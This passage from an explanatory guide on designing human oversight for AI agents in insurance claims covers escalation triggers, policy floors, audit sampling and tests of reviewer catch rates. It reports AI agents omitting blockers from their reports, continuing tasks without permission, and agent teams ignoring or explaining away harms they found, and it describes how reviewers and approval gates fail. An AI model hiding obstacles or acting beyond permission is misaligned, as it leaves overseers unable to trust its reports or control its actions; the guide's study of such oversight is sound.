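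Better instructions helped some models. The researchers told them that a wrong action was four times as bad as asking, which makes acting the better choice only when the chance of being right is above 75%. GPT-5-mini chose correctly between acting and asking 65% of the time at first, and 87% of the time when it had both this information and more time to reason. Qwen3.5-9B needed both to improve, from 62% to 79%. Training Qwen on worked calculations raised its score to almost 100%, including on film recommendations, which it had not seen in training. When the researchers removed the accuracy figure, the score fell to about 84% because the model made up its own figures.

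The training had taught the model to compare a probability with a threshold, which ordinary software can do in one line of code. Obtaining a reliable probability is harder, so the insurer would do better to spend its effort on that and keep the comparison outside the model.

Even an accurate agent may need to ask questions when information is missing. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, took programming and database tasks that leading models could usually solve and introduced three to five gaps into each. Of these gaps, 42% were missing facts, 36% were ambiguous requests and 22% were contradictory instructions. For example, a request for statistics on "quick pit stops" didn't define "quick". The agents could ask a simulated colleague, who answered only questions about one of the gaps.

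A database task counts as solved if the agent succeeded in at least one of three attempts.

| Model | Solved with full information | Solved when it had to ask | Gaps it resolved by asking | Questions that were relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86% | 5% | 14% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 17% | 23% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 35% | 59% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 39% | 61% | 54% |

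No model solved more than 10% of the programming tasks or resolved more than 37% of the gaps in them. The GPT models mostly made an assumption and carried on. Gemini asked more questions on the database tasks, but almost two thirds of them were irrelevant.

The test is deliberately harsh, because an agent fails a task if it misses a single gap. An agent with a 60% chance of spotting each of four gaps would find them all only 13% of the time. The share of gaps resolved is therefore a fairer measure, but it is still low for anyone relying on the agent to ask. All these models have newer successors, which may do better. Trinh and colleagues also found that training a smaller model to ask relevant questions improved its questions and its results, and that the gains carried over between programming and databases.

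Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 61% of the database gaps when it could explore the data, but only 11% when it had just the task description. So asking the agent at the start whether it has everything it needs will miss most problems. At the insurer, the agent may discover only after opening the repair invoice that nobody has recorded when the leak began.

Developers also want agents to push through obstacles, which can conflict with stopping to ask. OpenAI scrapped the planned October 2026 public release of GPT-6.1 Astra partly because the model could continue a task without asking the user's permission, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. The model had also become less likely to give up before finishing. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the right balance was hard to find.

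### Obstacles that agents don't report

An agent can also notice a problem and leave it out of its report. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* describes safety tests of the two models, which were released in November 2026. They scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. But in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers the problem in a section called "Blocker Deception".

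OpenAI found that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions. An insurer should add similar instructions but shouldn't rely on them. Suppose the agent can't open a surveyor's report, estimates the damage from photographs and marks the claim complete. An escalation gate that depends on the agent's account won't stop the claim. But the software's log records the failed attempt to open the file, so a fixed rule can use that entry to stop the claim.

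Dividing work among several agents can make such omissions more likely. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model. One task was to build a program that decides which patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions said the program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. It was impossible to do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost.

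The teams' programs caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than the single agent's. The gap was 59 percentage points with Anthropic's Mythos Preview, 36 with Opus 4.7 and about one with Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at three points. Good results from a single agent, or from a team on another task, are therefore weak evidence of how a new team will behave.

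The researchers used another model to label what happened in each run. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program and discover the harm. When they discovered it, they more often ignored it, explained it away or treated it as someone else's job. Differences in testing, discovery and attempted repairs statistically accounted for 84% of the gap on the sepsis task, though the link was weaker for news.

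Requiring the programmers to escalate safety concerns to the manager agent did not reliably close the gap. This may be because no agent was looking for faults, and an agent can't escalate a fault it hasn't found. The best results came from making one agent responsible for the safety of the whole program, with the power to change any part of it, and having the manager write down the safety requirements first. Even then, an eight-point gap remained for Opus 4.6 on the news task.

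The study covered only Claude models and had no human participants. It still suggests that, as a precaution, an insurer using separate agents to read files, interpret policies and set amounts should have one component check the complete claim before payment, including whether the earlier conclusions are consistent.

### Triggers that don't depend on the agent's opinion

Luo and Leon-Garcia (2026), in *Agent-Native Applications*, propose that an application's specification define the points where a person must step in, and that separate software enforce them. The insurer could define four kinds of trigger in this way:

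| Trigger | Example at the insurer | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | The customer bought the policy less than 30 days before the loss | Risks that nobody thought to write a rule for |
| Missing document | A claim for water damage has no plumber's report | A report that is in the file but doesn't give the cause |
| Unusual value | The invoice is more than twice the average for similar repairs | A wrong amount that looks ordinary |
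| Conflicting sources | The invoice is dated before the loss | Two documents that repeat the same mistake |

These triggers catch some confident mistakes because they don't depend on the agent's confidence. But they can still miss an error in data the agent supplied, such as a date it misread on a scanned invoice and entered in the database. For important fields, the insurer can have a second program extract the value, or ask the claimant to enter it in a form.

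Fixed triggers miss strange cases that satisfy every rule, but a model can sometimes catch them, so the insurer should use both and let either one stop a claim. The agent may add an escalation that the rules don't require, but it should not be able to cancel a required one.

### A minimum level that the agent cannot lower

Pacella, Papadia and Giliberti (2026), in *Governed Agentic Process Automation*, tested that arrangement on new employees' access to a company's systems. A contact-centre company supplied 166 synthetic employee profiles, which it considered representative of its real hiring. For each profile, a language model chose one of three levels of control, from least to most cautious: standard, enhanced or human approval. The company's policy required human approval for anyone with high data access who was a manager, executive or contractor, which covered 43 profiles (26%).

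The software calculates the minimum level, which the study calls the floor, from the profile's data fields. It then compares the floor with the model's proposal and applies whichever is more cautious:

**final level = max(model's proposal, policy floor)**

If the model proposes "enhanced" for a contractor with high data access, the software changes this to "human approval", blocks the sensitive access until someone signs off, and logs the correction. If the model's answer is unusable, the software applies the policy directly. When several rules cover the same person, the strictest one sets the minimum requirement.

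The researchers ran two small models with and without the floor:

| Model | Required approvals requested without the floor | With the floor | Unnecessary approval requests without the floor | With the floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 0 of 43 | 43 of 43 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 | 43 of 43 | 43 of 43 | 10 | 8 |

Qwen2.5 rated all 43 sensitive profiles "enhanced", one level too low. That rating reflected their higher risk but didn't trigger the human approval that the policy required. The model's overall accuracy on whether a person had to approve was still 74%, because the other 123 profiles didn't need approval. A manager who looked only at accuracy could have missed that none of the sensitive profiles was sent for approval. Comparing repeated runs wouldn't have helped with these profiles either, since the model gave all of them the same wrong level.

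The improvement with the floor was guaranteed because the same policy defined both the floor and the correct answers, so a working floor could only score 43 out of 43. The models' behavior without the floor is more informative, but the researchers had not given them the policy, so the study doesn't show how often Qwen2.5 would have missed approvals with the policy in its instructions. Both models were also small by current standards.

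Pacella and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed rule alone could have made this decision. Combining a rule with the model's judgment is more useful where policy sets a minimum and judgment can add to it. In their banking example, politically exposed customers, such as ministers, must always receive enhanced checks, and the model can recommend the same checks for other customers who look suspicious.

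The floor doesn't reduce unnecessary escalations, because it can only raise the level. It also depends on correct data and a correct policy. If someone records a contractor as a permanent employee, the software may set the floor too low. The study used only structured fields, so it didn't test whether hidden instructions in an email or an error in reading a document could defeat the gate. An insurer that receives claims as letters, photographs and invoices would face both problems.

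### Handing the case to a person

Suppose the agent had escalated the claim for the fallen ceiling. If it had written only "Please review this claim", the reviewer would have had six minutes to find the problem. A better approach would be for the agent to explain that the policy excludes slow leaks, that the plumber's report mentions "some weeks" and that the claimant noticed nothing until the ceiling fell, and then ask whether to pay, refuse or send a surveyor. Besides the usual contents of an approval request, the reviewer needs the policy and the plumber's report open at the relevant passages and a list of what the agent has already tried.

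The screen could hide the agent's preferred answer until the reviewer has given their own. The agent has just signalled that it may be wrong, so its preference is weak evidence, and showing it first makes automation bias more likely.

The answer to a narrow question shouldn't count as approval of the whole claim. A reviewer who decides that the leak was sudden has not checked the amount or the bank account. A large claim still has to pass the decision gate. The software should also check that the agent has applied the answer, for example by comparing its new proposal with the reviewer's decision on coverage.

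The agent's reason for stopping should determine who receives the question. A conflict between two policy clauses should go to a coverage specialist, and signs of a forged invoice should go to an investigator. The claimant can supply a missing photograph, but someone with no stake in the payment has to judge what it shows. If several claims raise the same question about a clause, the insurer should settle its meaning once and update the agent's instructions, which will save more time than answering each question faster.

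OpenAI says that when nobody answers, GPT-6 Astra makes sensible assumptions where appropriate but waits for input on consequential decisions. It can also continue with work that doesn't depend on the reply. That is reasonable for an office assistant, but in regulated work the model shouldn't decide which decisions are consequential. The insurer should list them in the software and apply its usual timeout rules to them.

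Even a good trigger can produce more questions than staff can answer. Suppose the 2% cut-off sends reviewers 300 claims a day. They complain, and a manager raises the cut-off to 5%, which reduces the number to 120. If the 180 claims no longer reviewed have an average error rate of 3%, the insurer saves €1,080 a day in reviews but loses about €1,620 to errors that reviewers would have caught. The queue shrinks the same afternoon, but the errors may take months to appear, so the change will look like a success and a manager under pressure may raise the cut-off again.

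A higher cut-off is sometimes right. If overloaded reviewers catch only 30% of errors, for example, the formula gives a cut-off of 4%. But before raising it, it is better to check which triggers produce the unnecessary questions. With €500 at stake, a trigger pays for itself if at least one in 83 of its escalations leads a reviewer to stop an error. If a trigger falls well short of that rate over several hundred cases, and no law or policy requires it, the insurer can narrow or remove it and leave the others unchanged.

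The escalation records can't show whether the cut-off is too high, because they contain only the claims the agent referred to a person. To find out, staff also have to check a random sample of the claims the agent handled without asking.

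## Audit gates: periodic review after the fact

Auditing a random sample of finished claims can reveal problems besides a badly set cut-off. Auditors can compare many claims, often after the outcome is known, while a reviewer at an advance gate sees one proposal at a time.

### What shows up only across many cases

If the insurer's agent used an outdated price list, it might pay €8 too little on every small repair. Few reviewers would notice an €8 error on one claim, and most small claims never reach a reviewer. Customers would lose €5,600 a day across the 700 daily claims that nobody reviews.

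Bias can go unnoticed in the same way. The agent might pay people in one district 10% less for similar damage, with every payment inside the normal range. Drift can also go unnoticed, such as when an error rate rises from 2% to 3% over six months. A random sample includes claims that raised no signal, so it also contains mistakes the agent made confidently, such as overlooking the exclusion for slow leaks.

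Software should search for patterns first, since it can compare the average payment for similar repairs across every record at almost no cost. Comparing error rates is expensive because someone has to read the files. To have an 80% chance of telling a 4% error rate in one district from a 2% rate in another, auditors would need to read about 1,140 claims from each district, which would cost almost €13,700 in total.

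An audit comes too late to stop an irreversible act, such as disclosing a diagnosis to the wrong person. Audits therefore suit actions that are reversible or that individually do little harm. Dayos uses them in roughly this way for its simplest IT tickets.

### Michigan's automated fraud findings

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used a computer system called MiDAS to decide whether people had obtained benefits by fraud. MiDAS predates AI agents, but it made consequential decisions in bulk, and the state reviewed most of them only afterwards.

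The people it accused faced quadruple penalties, and the state took money from their wages and tax refunds, according to Government Technology. The Michigan Supreme Court's opinion in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Ins. Agency* (2022) describes two of them. In December 2014 the agency told Grant Bauserman that he owed $19,910. He protested on time and sent his evidence, but the agency still seized his tax refund in June 2015 and did not declare its decisions void until that September. Teddy Broe missed his notices because the agency sent them to an online account he had stopped using when his benefits ended. He also lost his tax refunds before the agency reversed its finding.

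There were earlier warnings. The backlog of appeals passed 26,000 in April 2015, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016). Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports that only 8% of appeals upheld the fraud finding. The agency stopped issuing automated fraud findings in August 2015, but the results of its reviews came much later:

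| Review | Cases | Fraud findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| First partial review, December 2016 | 22,427 | 93% |
| Later batch, progress by May 2017 | Part of about 28,000 | 47.5% |
| Full review, August 2017: computer decided alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Full review, August 2017: computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

The figures for the full review, from Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), cover people who had never appealed. About 70% of the findings against them were wrong. In most of the reversed cases, the person had received too much money but had not intended fraud. An audit form with only "right" and "wrong" would not have recorded the difference between overpayment and fraud, which determined whether the person owed a penalty.

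The state also reversed 44% of the findings in cases sent to an investigator, so sending a case to one didn't guarantee a sound decision. The lower rate doesn't prove that investigators halved the errors, because the agency may have sent them a different kind of case.

The agency refunded $20.8 million. A separate lawsuit led to a $20 million settlement, which a court gave final approval in January 2024, more than ten years after the first automated findings. Pitt McGehee Palmer Bonanni & Rivers' *Bauserman Class Action Settlement Granted Final Approval* says more than 3,000 people could share it, an average of less than $6,700 each. The full review had covered cases against 49,910 people. Many could not join the lawsuit because a 2019 ruling limited it to those whose money the state first took on or after 9 March 2015, according to Legal News.

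A very small audit could have exposed the problem in the first month. If 85% of the computer-only findings were wrong from the start, an auditor who read two at random would have had a 98% chance of seeing at least one wrong finding, provided they could recognise it.

### How many cases to read

Rarer errors need larger samples. If a share *p* of cases is wrong, the chance that a random sample of *n* contains no wrong case is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one, that figure has to fall to 5%, which gives:

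**n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p)**

When 1% of cases are wrong, the sample has to include 299 cases. Reading them takes the insurer 30 hours and costs about €1,800. The formula assumes that auditors recognise every error they see. If they notice only 60% of errors, the visible error rate is 0.6%, and the sample has to grow to 498 cases, which cost almost €3,000 to read.

By the same arithmetic, auditors who find nothing wrong in *n* cases can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3 ÷ n. Drug researchers call this the rule of three. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting*, a study of a painkiller, used the rule in planning. If none of 1,250 patients had a liver problem, the true rate could still be as high as 2.4 per 1,000. If the insurer's auditors find no errors in 300 claims, they can be equally confident that the error rate is below about 1%, or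 below about 1.7% if they notice only 60% of errors. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises anyone who reads "no events" to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied and for how long.

If an agent is known to get 2% of claims wrong, a sample of 300 will contain about six errors, so finding an error is no surprise. The sample also gives only a rough estimate of the error rate, since six errors in 300 are compatible with a true rate from about 0.7% to 4.3%.

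Auditors will be unable to judge some files, perhaps because a report is missing, and they should not count these as passes. If six of the 300 claims are wrong and another 12 cannot be judged, the error rate in the sample is between 2% and 6%, and the insurer should report both numbers.

### Random samples and samples chosen for risk

Auditors find more errors per hour if they start with suspicious cases. *Proxy Confidence* (2026) tested this by planting an error in each agent run and allowing one tool call per run to be checked. Using a confidence score to choose the call led to a repair in 92% of runs on one test and 65% on another, compared with 42% and 40% when the call was chosen at random.

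But a sample chosen for risk can't show how often the agent is wrong overall. In Michigan, applying the 93% from the first batch to all the other cases would have greatly overstated the error rate. At the insurer, the usual danger is understating it, because a risk score gives low priority to mistakes that look routine.

Consider a fortnight in which the agent settles 9,800 claims without review. A risk score flags 800 of them, and auditors read some from each group:

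| Group | Claims | Auditors read | Wrong in the sample | Estimated wrong in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 800 | 200 (one in 4) | 20 | 80 |
| Not flagged | 9,000 | 180 (one in 50) | 2 | 100 |

Each error counts as four in the flagged group and 50 in the other, because each sampled claim represents that many claims. This gives an estimate of 180 errors, or 1.8% of claims. Dividing the 22 errors by the 380 files read would have given 5.8%. If the auditors had read only the flagged sample, they would have found 20 errors and learned nothing about the larger number among the ordinary-looking claims. *CARE* (2026), which covers customer-service agents, treats confirmed errors from selected cases as a lower bound on the defect rate.

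The estimate of 100 is very uncertain because it rests on two errors, and only a larger random sample would make it more reliable. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) also recommends choosing some audits at random so that an organisation can follow trends. It calculates that 17 random audits give a 99% chance of finding at least one failure when a quarter of the work is faulty, but says that spotting rarer failures early depends on risk cues.

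*Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) combines the two kinds of sample in a self-adjusting rule. The rule is designed for checks before a decision becomes final, but its logic also applies to later audits. An expert reviews every case below a confidence threshold and a small random share of those above it. The organisation sets a target for the share of the AI's errors that may go unreviewed. Errors found in the random checks raise the threshold, so the expert reviews more cases, while errors found below the threshold lower it slightly.

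With a 10% target and a 5% chance of a random check, one confident mistake raises the threshold 170 times as much as one expected mistake lowers it. This is because each error found at random represents about 20 that nobody saw, and the target allows only a few of those.

The guarantee holds even if the confidence scores are poor, but the expert then has to check more cases. In tests on safety screening, interview coding and data labelling, the share of errors that escaped generally stayed close to the target. Two limits matter in regulated work, as the rule assumes that the expert is never wrong and its guarantee is weak when errors are rare. With a 5% chance of a random check, the guaranteed margin of error is at least 20 divided by the number of errors so far, so the guarantee is useless until the agent has made well over 20 errors.

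### Fixed intervals and reviews after a change

Suppose the insurer audits its agent every two weeks and the agent works every day. If a fault appears just after the auditors draw a sample, the agent handles 14,000 claims before they draw the next one. One auditor needs about four working days to read 300 files, so the total reaches 18,000 by the time the auditor reports. If the fault spoils 1% of claims, it has affected 180 people by then.

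Spreading the same 300 reviews out, at about 21 claims a day, helps reveal large faults sooner. An agent with a 2% error rate would produce three or more errors in a day's sample less than 1% of the time. If a fault made a fifth of claims wrong, the first day's sample would have about an 82% chance of containing three or more errors. Small faults still take weeks to show, because detecting them depends on the total number of files read.

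Many faults begin with a change, so a change should trigger an audit even if the next scheduled one isn't due. IMDA lists technical triggers, such as a new model or a modified tool, along with changes in the business, worse performance and new legal requirements. It suggests a lighter review for small changes to a prompt and a full one for a new model. A designer should be careful about which changes get the lighter review, since altering one sentence about exclusions could affect every water-damage claim.

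A new version can also start with a small share of claims. The insurer could give it 100 a day for three days and have auditors read all 300 before it handles the rest. If the new version has a 10% error rate, it would get about 30 of those claims wrong, compared with 1,400 in a fortnight if it handled every claim from the start.

The insurer needs an extra audit after each known change, but it also needs to review a random sample regularly, because an agent may change without anyone releasing a new version. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in a report on managing the risks of agents, warn that an agent which keeps information between sessions may stop behaving as it did when the organisation approved it. They recommend that the monitoring run independently of the agent. Conditions outside the agent change too, for instance when fraudsters find a story that works.

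### What turns a report into a gate

An audit works as a gate only if managers have to act on a bad result. Somebody has to decide beforehand which results will restrict or suspend the agent, because after a bad result people can always argue for waiting for one more sample.

*HHS OIG's Corporate Integrity Agreement FAQ* describes an error limit that the US health department's inspector general wrote into agreements with health care providers. Reviewers first checked 50 randomly chosen claims. If the net financial error rate was 5% or more, they had to draw a larger sample and examine the provider's systems. Below 5%, the provider only had to report the result and refund any overpayments found. A sample of 50 is enough to expose a gross problem, but if 2% of claims are wrong, it will include no wrong claims 36% of the time. Underpayments can also offset overpayments in a net rate, which would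 make it a poor measure for an insurer that owes each customer the right amount.

Medical trials offer a model for limits that apply while evidence is still coming in. *Efficacy and safety of venous angioplasty of the extracranial veins*, the protocol for a trial in multiple sclerosis, set 4% as the highest acceptable rate of serious adverse events. The investigators must consider whether to continue once there is at least a 90% probability that the true rate exceeds 4%. According to the protocol's table, two events are enough among the first 13 to 27 patients, and five among 62 to 79.

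The insurer could set limits like these for a random sample of 300 claims that no one reviewed in advance:

| Audit result | Response |
|---|---|
| Up to 10 wrong | The agent continues, and staff correct the claims found |
| 11 to 14 wrong | The agent's payment limit falls from €2,000 to €500, and auditors draw a second sample |
| 15 or more wrong | The agent stops paying claims |
| One refusal sent without a person's decision | The agent stops sending refusals at once |

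If an agent's true error rate is still 2%, about 4% of audits would find 11 or more errors, and fewer than one in 500 would find 15 or more. If the rate had doubled to 4%, an audit with a limit of 11 would detect the change about 65% of the time. Checking 600 claims with a limit of 19 would raise this to about 87% without increasing the rate of false alarms.

If each audit has a 4% chance of a false alarm, a sound agent has roughly a two in three chance of at least one false alarm over 26 fortnightly audits. This is a good reason to make the first response a restriction and a second sample. The last row needs no statistics, because one such refusal proves that the gate before it failed.

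A named person must have the power to impose these limits without the consent of the manager whose targets depend on the agent. The software can make the agent's permission to pay expire every 18 days unless that person renews it, so that the agent stops if the audit is late.

That person also needs somewhere to send the work during a suspension. Reviewing the 700 unreviewed claims by hand would take 70 hours a day, which requires about nine extra reviewers. Without a plan for this, a suspension would leave claimants waiting, and few managers would order one. Restricting the agent on one type of claim is often more realistic. Bengio and colleagues describe graduated measures, from slowing the agent's tool calls to shutting it down.

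Stopping the agent protects only future claimants. When auditors find that the agent misread a clause, staff should also use the log to find every earlier claim that the same version decided under that clause. If there are 400 such claims, reading them takes 40 hours and costs €2,400. The insurer then pays what it owes with interest, corrects its letters and compensates people for losses that the delay caused.

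Michigan's experience suggests two rules for this work. The organisation should look for affected people itself, since the state reversed about 44,000 findings against people who had not appealed. It should also stop collecting money before the review begins. The agency later halted collections in another group of cases, those filed since March 2020, while it dealt with protests and appeals, according to Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Claimants in Bauserman case against UIA must return signed release* (2024). The same notice shows how slow repair can be. In July 2024, 377 possible members of the class action still had to return a form or risk losing their payment. Broe's case shows why the organisation should use more than one channel to reach people.

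### When audits can replace an advance gate

Bengio and colleagues say that organisations can relax approval requirements for agents that have demonstrated reliability. How much evidence this takes depends on what an error costs. Under the expected-loss rule, a gate stops paying for itself when the error rate falls below c ÷ (d × L). For the insurer, with a €6 review and a catch rate of 60%, that gives:

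| Loss from one error | Error rate below which the gate costs more than it saves | Clean audits needed | Clean audits needed if auditors notice 60% of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| €500 | 2% | About 150 | About 250 |
| €5,000 | 0.2% | About 1,500 | About 2,500 |
| €50,000 | 0.02% | About 15,000 | About 25,000 |

These figures give 95% confidence and assume that auditors find no errors at all. A single error raises the requirement by more than half.

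The evidence is practical to collect for common claims, because reviewers already read every case while the gate is in place, and a second person can recheck a random sample of the ones they approved unchanged. Rare and costly claims usually arrive too slowly to provide enough of it. If the insurer handles five claims a day where an error could lose €50,000, collecting 15,000 of them takes more than eight years, and the model will have changed many times by then. Evidence from small claims is not an adequate substitute, because large claims tend to involve more documents, unusual damage and more determined fraud.

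The insurer should therefore keep the gate on its largest claims, however good the audits look, and must keep it for refusals where the law requires a human decision. For mid-sized claims, it can reduce review in stages, from every claim to a random half, then a random fifth. Continuing some checks also helps because the calculation assumes a fixed error rate, but once fraudsters learn that nobody reads claims under €5,000, they will submit more of them. If a random one in five claims is still checked before payment, the insurer may notice the change before it has paid all the fraudulent claims.

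## Testing whether reviewers catch errors

Most of the calculations so far have assumed that the insurer's reviewers stop 60% of the wrong claims they see. To tell whether a gate is worth keeping, the insurer has to know its reviewers' actual catch rate as well as the agent's error rate, which audits measure. The software already records the approval rate, but that is a poor substitute for the catch rate.

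### Why a high approval rate proves nothing

If reviewers never reject a sound claim, the approval rate is 1 − p × d, where p is the agent's error rate and d is the catch rate. Very different gates can produce the same figure:

| Agent's error rate | Catch rate | Approval rate | Wrong claims approved per 1,000 reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2% | 100% | 98.8% | 0 |
| 2% | 60% | 98.8% | 8 |
| 6% | 20% | 98.8% | 48 |

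No amount of approval data can separate these cases, because one number can't determine two unknowns.

The same problem affects the best-known figures on how people supervise agents. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of the permission requests they see. An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. The company suspects that many people approve requests without reading them, and points out that the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes. The comparison shows that users are willing to say no, but some of the gap would exist even if everyone read everything, because most single commands are harmless and people also reject plans when they would have done the job differently.

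### How to plant errors safely

The direct test is to put claims with known errors into the queue and count how many the reviewers stop. The insurer could run it like this:

1. Someone outside the review team takes mistakes that past audits found, such as an overlooked exclusion, and builds test claims around them with invented claimants.
2. The executor holds a list of the test claims and refuses to pay them, whatever the reviewer answers. The program that sends letters does the same. Before the test begins, someone approves a test claim on purpose to check that both blocks work.
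3. Two test claims a day enter the queue among the 300 real ones. Reviewers know that tests take place but not when.
4. Staff record whether the reviewer stopped the claim and whether the reason was the right one.
5. The reviewer learns the result the same day, and staff remove the test claim from the insurer's totals.

The slow pace matters because reviewers who keep finding errors look harder for the next one. If the insurer planted all 50 errors in one day, about 16% of that day's claims would be wrong instead of the usual 2%. At two a day, the test takes 25 working days and costs €300 in reviewers' time.

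Suppose the reviewers catch 30 of the 50 planted errors. The catch rate is 60%, with a 95% interval of about 46% to 72%. The loss at which a review pays for itself is then between €415 and €650, which is precise enough for most decisions about where to put a gate. With 200 planted errors and the same catch rate, the interval would narrow to about 53% to 67%.

The result is much less informative about individuals. If five reviewers see ten planted errors each, one who catches six could have a true catch rate anywhere from 31% to 83%. Ranking staff on such figures would mostly reward luck. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) recommend planted errors, which they call canaries, and suggest that a reviewer who misses one could be given a break or retraining. They also warn that this monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that people start working to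 whatever the organisation measures. A reviewer who rejects everything would catch every planted error, so the insurer should also count rejections of sound claims.

Planting errors tests reviewers only on the kinds of error that somebody thought to plant. A second person can look for other kinds by rereading claims that reviewers approved, but that is slow. If 0.8% of approved claims are still wrong, a sample of 300 will contain two or three wrong claims on average.

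### A planted command and 1,053 testers

Anthropic ran a test of this kind on its own product. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and told them it was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did nothing, because only the text had changed.

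The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. They stopped about 17% when the command came early in a session and about 5% after they had answered 50 or more requests. This drop is consistent with approval fatigue, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures compare different people. Anthropic's automatic check, a language model that reviews each action, blocked 89% of the same commands, however long the session had lasted.

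Anthropic had an interest in the outcome, because it published these results to explain why it was replacing most permission requests with the automatic check. The testers also had no project of their own to protect, which probably made them less careful. And they were reviewing programming work, where no regulator requires the review. Still, the design is good, and the catch rate is far below the 60% in the claims example. At a catch rate of 13.6%, the insurer's reviews would pay for themselves only where an error costs more than €2,200. At 5%, the threshold would be €6,000.

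Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. A serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automatic check. This is weaker evidence, because users chose their own mode and another model graded the harm.

As users gain experience, they let agents run without manual approval more often. According to The Decoder, an Anthropic study from February 2026 found that new users did this with Claude Code in about 20% of sessions, and that the share passed 40% after roughly 750 sessions. Over the same period, the share of steps in which users interrupted the agent rose from about 5% to about 9%. Anthropic interprets this as users switching from checking each step to intervening when something goes wrong. That may be right, but nobody has shown that they interrupt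 at the right moments, and intervening later doesn't help if a payment has already gone out.

Some users effectively remove the gate. By June 2026, almost half the active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets certain commands run without approval, and Anthropic judges many of these rules broad enough to permit practically anything. A bank or insurer can prevent this by not letting reviewers change the gate's settings, but the reviewers will be just as tired and can still approve everything.

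### Rare errors are easier to miss

Experiments on visual search suggest that people miss more targets when targets are rare, even when they are trying to find them. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked volunteers to look for tools among overlapping pictures of objects, a task modelled on baggage screening. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when one image in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. A likely reason is that people who rarely find anything learn to stop looking sooner.

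A later study, *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), found a similar effect in regulated work. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a clinic's normal screening work over nine months, so that cancers remained rare. The radiologists missed 30% of these cancers. When radiologists read the same 100 cases in a single set, where half had cancer, they missed 12%.

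If reviewing claims followed the same pattern as the tool search, fewer claims would go through wrong with a more accurate agent, even though reviewers would miss a larger share of its errors. With an agent that is wrong 10% of the time, reviewers would miss 16% of the errors, and 1.6% of all claims would go through wrong. With an agent that is wrong 1% of the time, they would miss 30%, but only 0.3% of claims would go through wrong. Each review would be worth less, because errors would be rarer and reviewers would catch a smaller share of them. An error would have to cost the insurer about €860, rather than about €70, for a review to pay for itself. Reading a claim file is a different task from scanning an image, so an insurer should measure the effect on its own staff before relying on these figures.

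### Professionals with a biased adviser

Approval fatigue makes people stop reading, but automation bias can mislead even a reviewer who reads every word. The opposite fault, algorithm aversion, is ignoring good advice because it came from a machine.

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested for both in 2023 with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). Members of the public first took a test of simple sums and played a game in which they decided how much of a loan to repay. The professionals then chose whom to hire or lend to from 12 pairs of these "applicants", and they earned more if the applicant they picked had done well.

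One group decided alone. A second received recommendations from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and a third received them from a "generic" AI that used both, favouring men strongly and Germans mildly. The researchers told the third group that relying on this AI might lead them to discriminate, and the screen showed how each characteristic had affected the grade.

The professionals followed the fair and generic AI systems equally. Those who decided alone slightly favoured women. The fair AI removed that preference, while the generic AI turned it into discrimination against women and also led to discrimination against Italians. Yet the professionals didn't follow either system very closely. Even when the AI graded one applicant clearly higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, and Gaudeul and colleagues describe the overall pattern as algorithm aversion.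 A low approval rate is therefore no better proof of good oversight than a high one, though a manager might take it for healthy scepticism.

The result is less damning than it seems, for two reasons. First, the professionals had a financial incentive to follow the biased, generic AI, because their pay depended on performance and the generic AI predicted performance more accurately than the fair one (about 92% against 85% in the loan task). Second, although the participants came from regulated work, the applicants and decisions were artificial.

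However, the pay arrangement resembles a real job. In interviews with 13 of the participants, people put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI. They also said they rarely find out whether a decision was right. Telling reviewers to watch for bias is unlikely to be enough if their targets reward something else. EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission's own summary of the research, concludes that human oversight alone does not prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it.

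### Approval as a formality at Cigna

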